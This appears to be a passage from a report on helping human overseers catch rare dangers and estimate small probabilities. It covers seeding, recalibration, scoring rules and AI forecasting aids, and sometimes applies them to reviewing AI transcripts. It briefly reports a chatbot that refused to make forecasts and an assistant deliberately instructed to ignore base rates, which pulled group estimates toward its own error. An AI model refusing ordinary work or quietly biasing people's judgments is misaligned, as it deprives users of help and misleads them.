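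The realism of the fictional threats also matters. If a projected gun has slightly wrong shading or sits oddly among the clothes, a screener could learn to spot those flaws, score well every month and still miss a real gun.

### Balanced feedback on blood cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) varied both the feedback and the form of the answers in a working labeling operation. They used DiagnosUs, the app from the skin-lesion study, where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were abnormal. Two thirds of the images were the actual labeling work, and 20% of these were abnormal. Participants received no feedback on them. The remaining third had known answers, and participants received feedback on those.

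For some participants, 20% of the feedback images were abnormal, as in the actual work. For others, 50% were abnormal, which raised the share among all the images they saw to 30%. Two of the four groups answered yes or no, and the other two gave a probability.

With matching feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the abnormal cells and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the normal ones. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer abnormal cells and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer.

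Under the threshold rule, equal error rates are best only when a miss is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the prevalence. A miss would have to be 4 times as bad at 20% prevalence and 999 times as bad at 0.1%. An organization that considers a miss less harmful than that should want its overseers to remain somewhat reluctant to flag cases.

Adding reviewers does not reliably solve the problem. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which students without feedback missed 51% of the abnormal cells when these made up 10% of the images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting reinforces the answer that most members of a group already tend to give. If three reviewers err independently and each has a 45% chance of catching a bad case, the chance that at least two catch it is only about 43%.

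### Correcting the stated probability

Participants who gave probabilities offered another way to fix the problem, since Epping and colleagues could correct their numbers afterward. They used a formula called linear in log odds:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is a person's stated probability, f is the corrected probability and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds. An α above 1 moves estimates away from 50%, and an α between 0 and 1 moves them toward 50%. A positive β raises every estimate, and a negative β lowers every estimate. With α = 1 and β = 0, the estimates stay the same. Software picks the values of α and β that best fit the person's past estimates to the known answers.

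Suppose α is 2 and β is 2.3 (invented values), and someone puts the chance that a cell is abnormal at 35%.

1. The odds are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, and their logarithm is −0.62.
2. Doubling that gives −1.24, and adding 2.3 gives 1.06.
3. Reversing the logarithm gives odds of 2.89, which is a probability of 2.89/3.89, or 74%.

The same correction raises an estimate of 10% only to 11%, so it can flag cells that fell just short of the cutoff without also flagging those that looked clearly normal.

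As long as α is positive, the formula keeps a person's estimates in the same order, so it cannot make that person better at telling abnormal cells from normal ones. It improves calibration and, if the organization flags everything above a fixed cutoff, changes how many cases get flagged.

That helps explain why correcting each person's estimates seemed to fail in Epping and colleagues' condition with 20% abnormal feedback images, where misses rose to about 60% while false alarms fell to about 3%. They warn that individual correction can be unstable when each person has judged few images with known answers, and that it can overcorrect when bad cases are rare. The cutoff also contributed, because only images with estimates above 50% counted as flagged.

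Out of 1,000 cells, 200 of them abnormal, the participants missed roughly 75 and raised 100 false alarms before the correction. After it, they missed 116 and raised 24 false alarms. Total errors fell from about 175 to 140, so the correction did harm only if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, which it usually is when the danger is severe.

A lower cutoff would have been the natural remedy. If probabilities are well calibrated and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the organization should flag every case with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. Keeping a 50% cutoff after recalibrating people treats the two errors as equally bad.

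### Correcting a group's average

Epping and colleagues then averaged the corrected estimates of nine people for each image. These averages were far too low and still missed about 55% of the abnormal cells. In one typical set, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed abnormal cells. Averaging contributes to this because a few doubters can pull the average below 50% even when most of the group is fairly sure.

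A second correction, fitted to the averages themselves, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms still only about 3%. By comparison, yes-or-no votes from nine people missed 28%.

The 60% is for one person's judgments and the 9% is for nine people's combined, so the two figures don't show that correcting a group is better than correcting individuals. By the usual formulas, d' was about 1.7 for the corrected individuals and 3.2 for the corrected group. Pooling nine judgments produced that difference. The second correction cannot have done so, because it preserves the order of the estimates, but it did put the pooled estimates on the right side of the cutoff. An organization with one overseer per case cannot expect the same improvement, though it may be able to assign nine readers to a small set of doubtful cases.

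The benefit extended to image classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on the different sets of labels. Classifiers trained on labels with many misses also missed many abnormal cells. Human reviewers who are reluctant to call cells abnormal can therefore cause the detection tool meant to help them to miss cases too.

### Prevalence has to match, or be corrected

A correction fitted to seeded cases depends on bad cases being as common in real work as in the seeded set. This was true in Epping's 20% condition. But when bad cases are extremely rare in real work, a seeded set with enough of them to learn from usually has a higher share of them than real work does.

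Suppose 10% of the cases an organization uses to fit its correction are bad, but only 0.1% of its real cases are. The odds of a bad case are about 111 times lower in the real work, so the organization needs to divide the corrected odds by 111, which turns an estimate of 50% into about 0.9%. In the formula, this means subtracting ln(111), or about 4.7, from β. Without this step, the system would report far too much danger. The adjusted result still depends on the organization's estimate of how rare real bad cases are, and on whether overseers judge the seeded ones as they would judge real ones.

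Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases: one that matches real prevalence, for measuring performance, and one with whatever prevalence best counteracts the overseers' bias. If only one case in thousands is bad, the first set would have to be enormous, so the adjustment to β may be the only practical option.

### Changing the person or correcting the output

The choice between seeding and recalibration depends partly on why overseers miss things. In the eye-tracking experiment, more than half of the targets that students missed without seeding were ones they never looked at. An overseer who never reads the one alarming line in a transcript will rate that transcript like a safe one, and no formula can tell the two apart afterward. Seeding can help because it draws attention to the right features. But if an overseer notices the line, puts the risk at 35% and lets the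 transcript pass, recalibration or a lower cutoff may help.

Recalibration stops helping when the system is off, because it doesn't change how the person judges. Practice with many bad cases, by contrast, can leave overseers more willing to flag cases for hours or days, though the evidence comes from volunteers judging skin lesions. Recalibration is therefore not enough where overseers must be able to work without the tool or check the tool itself.

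Recalibration is easier to control, however. An organization can quickly change a cutoff, test it on old cases to see how many flags it would have produced, and change it back. It is harder to correct people who have become too ready to flag cases. But recalibration requires probabilities, which many overseers don't record, and enough cases with known outcomes to fit the formula for each person or group.

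An organization that uses both seeded practice cases and recalibration has to refit the correction whenever it changes the practice cases. If seeding makes overseers more willing to flag cases, their stated probabilities probably rise too, and a correction fitted before the seeding began will push those probabilities too high.

### Practicing for a disaster nobody has seen

Both approaches need known bad cases, but the worst outcome may be one that has never happened. Becker's second experiment is discouraging here because participants got no better at finding the letter that never appeared in the seeded displays. The University of Illinois reported a similar limit in 16 young adults, who learned to spot knives in X-ray images of luggage, but whose improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size.

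People can miss rare types of target even within a familiar category. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items. Each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared reduced the detection rate by about the same amount. In mammography, one particular sign of cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases, although cancer as a whole is about ten times as common. Adding practice cancers without regard to type could leave readers almost as likely to miss that sign as before.

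The seeded cases don't have to be exact copies of the real ones. In Wolfe's luggage experiment, the guns and knives in the practice blocks were different from those in the ordinary bags, and the blocks still helped. Chen and Howe describe another experiment from the same work in which people found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently. Frequent water bottles did not improve detection of rare guns. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general, but they have not tested this. The equivalent for AI transcripts would be to seed examples of many different ways a system can exceed its permissions. Readers might learn the general idea, or only the particular commands and phrases the examples share.

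Overseers can also practice on safe cases. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognize 14 categories of permitted items and never practiced on threats. They could then search simulated baggage effectively by ruling out what they recognized. This method suits unprecedented dangers because trainers don't have to guess what those dangers will look like. It could also produce many false alarms in work where new but harmless items are common, because those items are as unfamiliar as new threats.

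An organization can measure how well its overseers handle unfamiliar dangers by leaving one kind of bad case out of practice. Months later, it adds a few of these cases to their work without warning and compares the share they catch with the share they catch of the practiced kinds. The result will probably overstate their ability somewhat, because the test includes only cases that someone in the organization could imagine.

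## AI help in estimating small probabilities

Organizations can plant known bad cases among safe ones, but they cannot do the same for forecasts because no one yet knows which disasters will happen next year. Overseers who estimate the chance of a disaster therefore have to learn from real outcomes, and rare events provide very few. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups with excellent calibration. People in all three groups soon find out whether they were right.

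### How scores treat small probabilities

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with a score, most commonly the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If someone gives a 40% chance that a president will lose office this year, the score is 0.16 if the president stays and 0.36 if the president goes. Some tournaments add up the squared differences for every possible answer, as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes, so their scores run from 0 to 2.

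The logarithmic score, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what happened. The same forecaster scores 0.51 nats if the president stays and 0.92 if the president goes. Both scores are "proper", which means people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

Call the true probability p and the stated one q. The expected Brier score is

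p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Even a perfect forecaster has to accept the last term, so the cost of a wrong estimate is (q − p)². Under the logarithmic score, the cost is

p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

| True chance | Stated chance | Cost in Brier score | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
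| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a tenfold overstatement of a rare risk less than a hundredth as heavily as saying 60% when the truth is 50%. Forecasters can therefore improve their Brier scores more by working on almost anything other than rare risks. The logarithmic score penalizes the tenfold overstatement about a third as heavily as the 60% error, and it penalizes understating the risk twice as heavily as overstating it.

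The Brier score can favor a forecast that calls a real danger impossible over one that overestimates its small probability. *The problem with the Brier score* illustrates this flaw with constant forecasts of an unlikely event. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of zero adds 0.000001 to the expected penalty, while a forecast of 0.3% adds 0.000004. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs even once, and no later forecasts can offset it.

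The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for rare risks, but it can't make up for a lack of events. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 5% chance that none of them happens. So it takes about 300 forecasts without an event to rule out a risk of 1% with reasonable confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Until an event occurs, a forecaster who always gave a probability of zero has the best record under either score.

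*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines events with a true probability of 0.1%, using between 2,000 and 20,000 observations. It recommends checking, before any results come in, whether the expected amount of data is enough to tell rival forecasts apart. An overseer who makes one estimate a year would clearly have too little data to do so.

### Training forecasters without AI

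The best-known training in estimation comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered and won four yearly forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 political and economic events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's training module. It taught forecasters to look at several reference classes (groups of similar past events) before considering the details of the case, to average estimates from different sources, to use decision trees, and to watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. The module also included questions to check their understanding.

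Untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.189, while trained people in teams averaged 0.136, or 28% lower. Training explains only part of that difference, because teams also beat individuals in the project's randomized comparisons four years in a row. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* calls a 2016 study of a single hour of training by Chang and colleagues "especially compelling". The forecasters worked on new, real questions, a harder test than the questionnaires in most debiasing research.

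None of this shows that the training improves estimates of rare risks. Mellers and colleagues don't report separate results for events with a probability below 5%, and better estimates for those events would hardly affect a Brier score.

They do report that small distinctions between probabilities can carry information. They and their colleagues rounded people's forecasts to the midpoints of seven equal categories, so that every forecast from 0% to 14% became about 7%, and scored them again. This worsened the average Brier score of "superforecasters", the top 2% of forecasters each year, by 10.4%. With the unequal categories that the US intelligence community uses, the loss was 6.1%. The result did not depend on extreme forecasts, so it doesn't show that superforecasters can tell 1% from 0.1%. But anyone who does have that skill would be unable to show it on a form that offers only "remote",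 "very unlikely" and so on.

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course in calibration on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course took three to four hours and combined videos, techniques for questioning one's own estimates, and six practice tests with feedback. About a week before the course and again about two days after it, the analysts answered 40 questions about city populations. For 20 of them, they judged whether a statement about the populations of two cities was true and said how confident they were. For the other 20, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

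The course reduced the analysts' overconfidence about their ranges but made them even more underconfident about the true-or-false statements. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, which looks like almost perfect calibration only because the two opposite errors nearly cancel out. People who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught analysts to be less confident, whether or not they needed to be.

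Becoming less confident about a rare risk usually means moving the estimate toward 50%. If the true probability is 1%, that would improve an estimate of 0.01% but worsen an estimate of 5%.

The test also contained no rare events. Analysts rated their confidence in each true-or-false answer from 50% to 100%, so they could express a 2% chance only by choosing the opposite answer with 98% confidence. Twenty questions were too few to check whether such estimates were accurate.

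An app can deliver similar training more cheaply. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students each make 52 forecasts of college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training, which took less than 30 minutes and had no instructor, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was not about football, so the skill apparently transferred. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. 52 forecasts per person are far too few to show whether anyone's 1% estimates were right.

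### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Assistants based on large language models (LLMs) can raise people's accuracy without a training course. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and analyzed forecasts from 991 of them. One chatbot, based on GPT-4 Turbo, followed superforecasters' advice, such as starting from base rates. For the second, the researchers instructed the same model to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The comparison group had an older, weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

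People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the comparison group's, and those with the deliberately bad one made errors 28% smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the bad one did worse on all six questions. For example, its forecast for the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December 2023 was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

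One odd question, about Bitcoin's network hash rate, explains some of this. Hash rate is a measure of computing power, but some people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant led people to give much higher estimates, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the data.

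Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder, even if the model's own forecasts are poor. The assistants may also look better than they are, because the comparison group used an older model that could have worsened its forecasts. Nobody forecast without a chatbot, so this can't be checked.

Another possible explanation is that any capable model saves people from wild guesses, but a biased one also pulls the whole group toward its own mistake. When the Bitcoin question was excluded, the median forecasts of people with the bad assistant had nearly twice the error of the comparison group's (0.28 against 0.15, in standardized units), although the average person with the bad assistant was more accurate. A manager who saw only that individual accuracy had risen by 28% would not discover that the assistant was ignoring base rates.

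All six questions were about quantities, such as the number of flights in operation on a certain day, rather than probabilities. A model trained on a wide range of text can estimate how large such numbers are, but it has no comparable basis for estimating how often a new kind of system fails.

The experiment also had no later session without the assistant, so it cannot show whether anyone became a better forecaster.

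Later work has combined AI and human forecasts after both were made. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, the system alone did slightly worse than the market, but a mixture of the two did better than the market alone. An organization could similarly collect its overseers' unaided estimates and then combine them with the system's, though the overseers would learn nothing from the combination.

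### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this result on its own benchmark, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

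Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams was about 20 points.

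Some of the people who dispute or support parity between AI and human forecasters have a commercial interest in the answer. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. De Neufville, who wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), works with an AI forecasting company. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind as AI systems took five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition. Good Judgment's objection does not apply to the Metaculus results, because people and bots there forecast the same questions in the same season. Dominus (2026) objects in *The copier line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions. None of the 527 forecasters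 it had tested by August 2026 reliably did better than that price, so a good score on those questions may owe much to copying.

For overseers, calibration on unlikely events matters more than these rankings. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge their forecasts toward 50%. A model might give 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%, and 95% to a certain one, because "unexpected things might happen". For a rare disaster, the same hedging means overstating the risk.

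Their system corrects this with a formula closely related to the one for recalibrating people's probabilities. Such a correction can improve scores on ordinary questions and still be badly wrong on rare ones. If it doubles the logarithm of the odds, an estimate of 2% becomes 0.04%, and no realistic number of test questions could show which figure is closer to the truth. Asking several AI systems would not settle which is closer either, since they may share the same error. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the problems that still need work.

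Forecasts of AI progress are a worrying example because forecasters have given low probabilities to events that then happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. One such surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Anyone overseeing AI systems should be wary of relying on low probabilities from forecasters whose skill is in other subjects.

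### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People might improve their estimates by arguing with one another, even when the outcomes won't be known in time to check them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried this in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in the relevant fields. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some about the next few years and others about the survival of humanity. They also tried to persuade those who disagreed with them.

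The debate produced "minimal convergence of beliefs", according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that cites the published results. The chatbot in the conspiracy experiments could settle questions with facts from the public record, but neither side in this debate could.

The organizers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions had answers. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about catastrophic risks.

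This was a weak test because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, leaving little variation in accuracy to correlate with any belief. Many of the questions also concerned trends that change slowly. Still, the participants' accuracy records would not have helped an organization choose between an optimist's estimate and a pessimist's.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. An overseer who used the same rule to predict rare disasters would score well until one happened.

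The rule would have missed some important surprises. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. On three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a chance of between 7% and 20%. All four forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve, so their errors are not independent, but all four underestimated its progress.

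Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. An AI system that debates such a risk with an overseer has the same problem. The debate may well change the overseer's estimate, but nobody could check whether the new estimate was better.

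### Aids that work without outcomes

Some aids work without predicting what will happen. They help people use the evidence they already have or find contradictions in what they say, and AI systems can provide all of them cheaply. Their logic is much more certain than their value for estimating very small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, from the tournament's organizers, listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among the topics they still had to study.

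The overseer starts with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and looks at how often they went wrong. An AI system can search for several reference classes and show how much the estimate depends on which one the overseer uses. Schoenegger and colleagues describe an earlier method in which forecasters built their own reference classes from historical databases and did better than statistical models. The Good Judgment Project also taught forecasters to use reference classes, but always together with other advice.

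A reference class without any disasters still provides an upper limit on the risk. If similar plants have run for a total of 500 years without an explosion, the data rule out annual risks above about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by 500) with 95% confidence, but they cannot show that the risk is as low as 0.01%. The upper limit applies to a new plant only if it resembles the old ones.

In **decomposition**, the overseer breaks a small probability into larger ones that are easier to judge. Suppose a new control system has a 4% chance of containing a serious fault, tests have a 25% chance of missing it, and a missed fault has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of disaster. Seeding is useful again here, since engineers can plant known faults and count how many the tests miss.

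Errors also multiply, so if each of the three numbers is double its true value, the result is eight times too high. Each later number must be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the faults that testing misses are the worst ones, the last figure might be 40% instead of 10%, and the risk would be 0.4%. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster.

Mellers and colleagues list decomposition as a promising method and included decision trees in their training, but they did not measure the separate effect of decomposition. AI systems may help less with this than their rankings suggest, because decomposition depends on conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another occurs. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts believed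 they still trailed top superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to measure this kind of skill. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with one thing changed and count how often each outcome follows. The same approach could give overseers feedback on small probabilities, because 100,000 runs of a simulation are enough to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. It is an open question whether skill gained in a game would transfer to a real plant or AI system.

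An AI system can place an estimate beside known risks. For instance, Mellers and colleagues put an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, and in a flood at 1 in 8 million. The risk-ladder experiments showed that such comparisons can reduce gross overestimates.

The analysts' course instead asked people to imagine choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if their judgment is right and a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they prefer one, they adjust their stated confidence until they have no preference. For a risk of 0.1%, the wheel would have one winning slot in 1,000. Kelly and Mandel tested this exercise only as part of the whole course, which did not improve calibration on both tasks.

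**Coherence checks.** An AI system can ask about the same risk in several ways and point out answers that cannot all be true. Someone who puts a steady annual risk at 1% should put the chance of at least one event in ten years at about 9.6%. If they say 2%, at least one answer is wrong. Likewise, "a fire that starts in the control room" cannot be more likely than "a fire". Passing these checks does not show that an estimate is right, because a person who consistently says 0.1% and one who consistently says 1% both pass.

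**Averaging.** In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The method of averaging matters a great deal for small probabilities. The Good Judgment Project's best formula used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds from n forecasters together and takes the nth root. In the earlier example of forecasts of 0.01% and 1%, this gives about 0.1%, while an ordinary average gives about 0.5%.

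The geometric mean can also hide a warning. If nine overseers say 0.01% and a tenth says 10%, the ordinary average is 1%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only about 0.02%. The tenth overseer may be careless with numbers, or may have seen a cracked valve that the others missed. An AI system that collects the estimates should therefore flag such a gap and ask for reasons before combining them.

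## Checking for overcorrection

Seeding, feedback and warnings can each overcorrect an overseer's judgment, pushing it past the best point and into the opposite error. An overseer who used to miss too many bad cases may start flagging far too many safe ones. The reverse can also happen, as in the blood-cell study, where recalibration cut false alarms but raised misses.

The threshold rule, rather than the overseer's old habit, gives the best threshold, since the habit may be what needed correcting. Layher and Miller (2020) call knowingly changing one's threshold when prevalence or the stakes change "strategic criterion shifting", and note that it can improve decisions.

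More flags can mean better judgment. Ridley's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* describes an analysis of more than 5 million UK screening episodes. Lower recall rates went together with more interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Facilities also differ in other ways, but some were probably recalling too few women.

People may also change too little. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, a study that included a "security patrol" task, people had to avoid one critical kind of error. They could hardly tell the items apart (d' was about 0.15), so they should nearly always have given the safer answer. They moved their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough to eliminate the critical errors, even with feedback after every answer.

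### What one more catch costs

Suppose overseers review 100,000 cases, of which 100 (0.1%) are bad. Training cuts the share of bad cases they miss from 40% to 20%, but raises the share of other cases they wrongly flag from 2% to 6%. They now catch 20 more bad cases and raise 3,996 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra catch. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 200 times as harmful as a false alarm.

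By the usual formulas, d' hardly changes (2.3 to 2.4), while the criterion falls from 0.90 to 0.36. The overseers have mostly become readier to flag. Whether they have overcorrected depends on the harm of a miss:

| Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Total harm before | Total harm after | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,998 | 7,994 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 9,998 | 9,994 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 41,998 | 25,994 | 0 |

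If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the old criterion was about right and the training did harm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the overseers are still too reluctant to flag. If it is 200 times as bad, their criterion has gone from too strict to too lenient by about the same amount, and a smaller change would have been better than either the old criterion or the new one.

A smaller change helps because each further catch adds more false alarms than the last. The first extra catch at the old criterion adds about 125 false alarms, while the next one at the new criterion would add about 425. The average over the whole change is only 200, so an organization deciding whether to go further should look at the false alarms added by the latest catches instead of the average.

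The number of false alarms per extra catch also depends heavily on prevalence. With the same changes in the two error rates, each extra catch brings about 5 more false alarms if 4% of cases are bad, about 66 at the 0.3% usual in breast screening, and about 200,000 if one case in a million is bad. A shift that looks acceptable in a laboratory can therefore produce too many false alarms to be practical at work.

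### Exaggerated feedback about misses

Two groups of researchers have deliberately misled people about their misses, to see whether this would make them flag more.

Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, started from the idea that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. If half of 1,000 displays contain a target, someone with a d' of 2.36 would balance the errors by missing 12% of the targets and raising false alarms on 12% of the other displays. If only 100 contain a target, the same person would make 30 errors of each kind, missing 30% of the targets but raising false alarms on only about 3% of the other displays.

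If people try to balance their errors, those who overestimate how many targets they miss should flag more. In one experiment, people searched displays for a letter and won or lost points for their answers. Some got feedback that was mostly accurate but, on 20% of the displays without a target, gave the impression that they had missed one. They found more targets and raised more false alarms than people who got no false feedback. This feedback also makes targets seem more common, so the result doesn't prove that people were balancing their errors.

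Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried a version without points. Sixty people with no medical training each judged 500 mammograms, 20 of which (4%) had a cancerous mass pasted in. After each of four blocks, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third got no feedback. Everyone in a group got the same figures, regardless of how well they had done.

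The table compares the group that got the bad news with the group that got no feedback, using Cohen's d for the size of each difference.

| Measure | Effect of the bad news |
|---|---|
| Misses | Fewer (1.63) |
| False alarms | More (1.29) |
| Criterion | Readier to flag (1.97) |
| d' | No significant difference between the three groups |

These are very large effects for four short messages. People who got bad news also took longer to decide that a mammogram was clear, so they were searching more carefully as well as flagging more readily. Good news had no detectable effect on errors, but the people who got it gave themselves the highest ratings for effort and care, while those who got bad news gave themselves the lowest. A trainer relying on these self-ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which message changed behavior.

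Caruso and colleagues call the new criterion "overly liberal" and say it reversed the usual bias. Kunar and colleagues claim only that the feedback reduced the low-prevalence effect. Neither description settles whether people overcorrected. At a prevalence of 4%, a neutral criterion is best if a miss is 24 times as harmful as a false alarm. Anyone who considers a missed cancer worse than that should want people to lean toward flagging.

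The feedback looks more clearly harmful in a second experiment, with 40 new people. Those in the feedback group read that they were making too many errors of both kinds. Their supposed false-alarm rate was about 16%, against 5% for most people. They should have tried to reduce both errors, but they raised more false alarms than the group without feedback (d = 1.03), and the small drop in misses could have been due to chance (d = 0.45). Each person saw only 20 cancers, so the experiment measured misses much less precisely than false alarms and may have failed to detect a real benefit.

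Even accurate feedback can have this effect. In a thesis experiment by de Haan, 51 people searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with short training blocks between long stretches in which knives were rare. Some got feedback on every training image, some got none, and some got it only when they missed a knife. The last group became the most willing to flag a knife and raised more false alarms. An AI tutor that accurately points out every miss but never mentions false alarms could likewise make overseers too quick to flag risks.

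Kunar and colleagues also tried an honest message. Before searching the mammograms, 20 people read a passage about the harm that wrong diagnoses do and the lives that better screening could save, while another 20 read a neutral one. Those who read about the harm missed fewer cancers (d = 0.87), with no detectable rise in false alarms (d = 0.07). Their d' was not reliably higher, so false alarms may have risen by an amount the experiment was too small to detect. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people find letters but made no difference with mammograms.

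### Better judgment or general distrust

Misinformation researchers have argued for years over the same problem. In *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played, players build a following by spreading misinformation and so learn six common tricks, such as impersonating others and stirring up outrage. *Good News about Bad News*, a randomized experiment, reports that players rate false headlines as less reliable afterward (d = 0.60), but someone who had learned to distrust everything would do the same.

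Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game to separate the two explanations. They used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of true headlines counted as "true" against the share of false headlines counted as "true" at each possible cutoff. With headlines rated from 1 to 7, the first cutoff counts everything rated 2 or more as "true", the next everything rated 3 or more, and so on. The area under the curve is the chance that a random true headline gets a higher rating than a random false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and a uniform shift in ratings barely affects it unless many ratings reach the end of the scale.

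Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination. Players simply trusted all the headlines less. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, list such results for a longer series of studies, some of which appear here:

| Experiment | Gain in discrimination (d) | Rise in distrust (d) |
|---|---|---|
| *Good News about Bad News*, players | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.47 |
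| Leder and colleagues, game only | −0.05 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Leder and colleagues, game plus exercises with feedback | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Iyengar and colleagues, in India | 0.45 | 0.15 |

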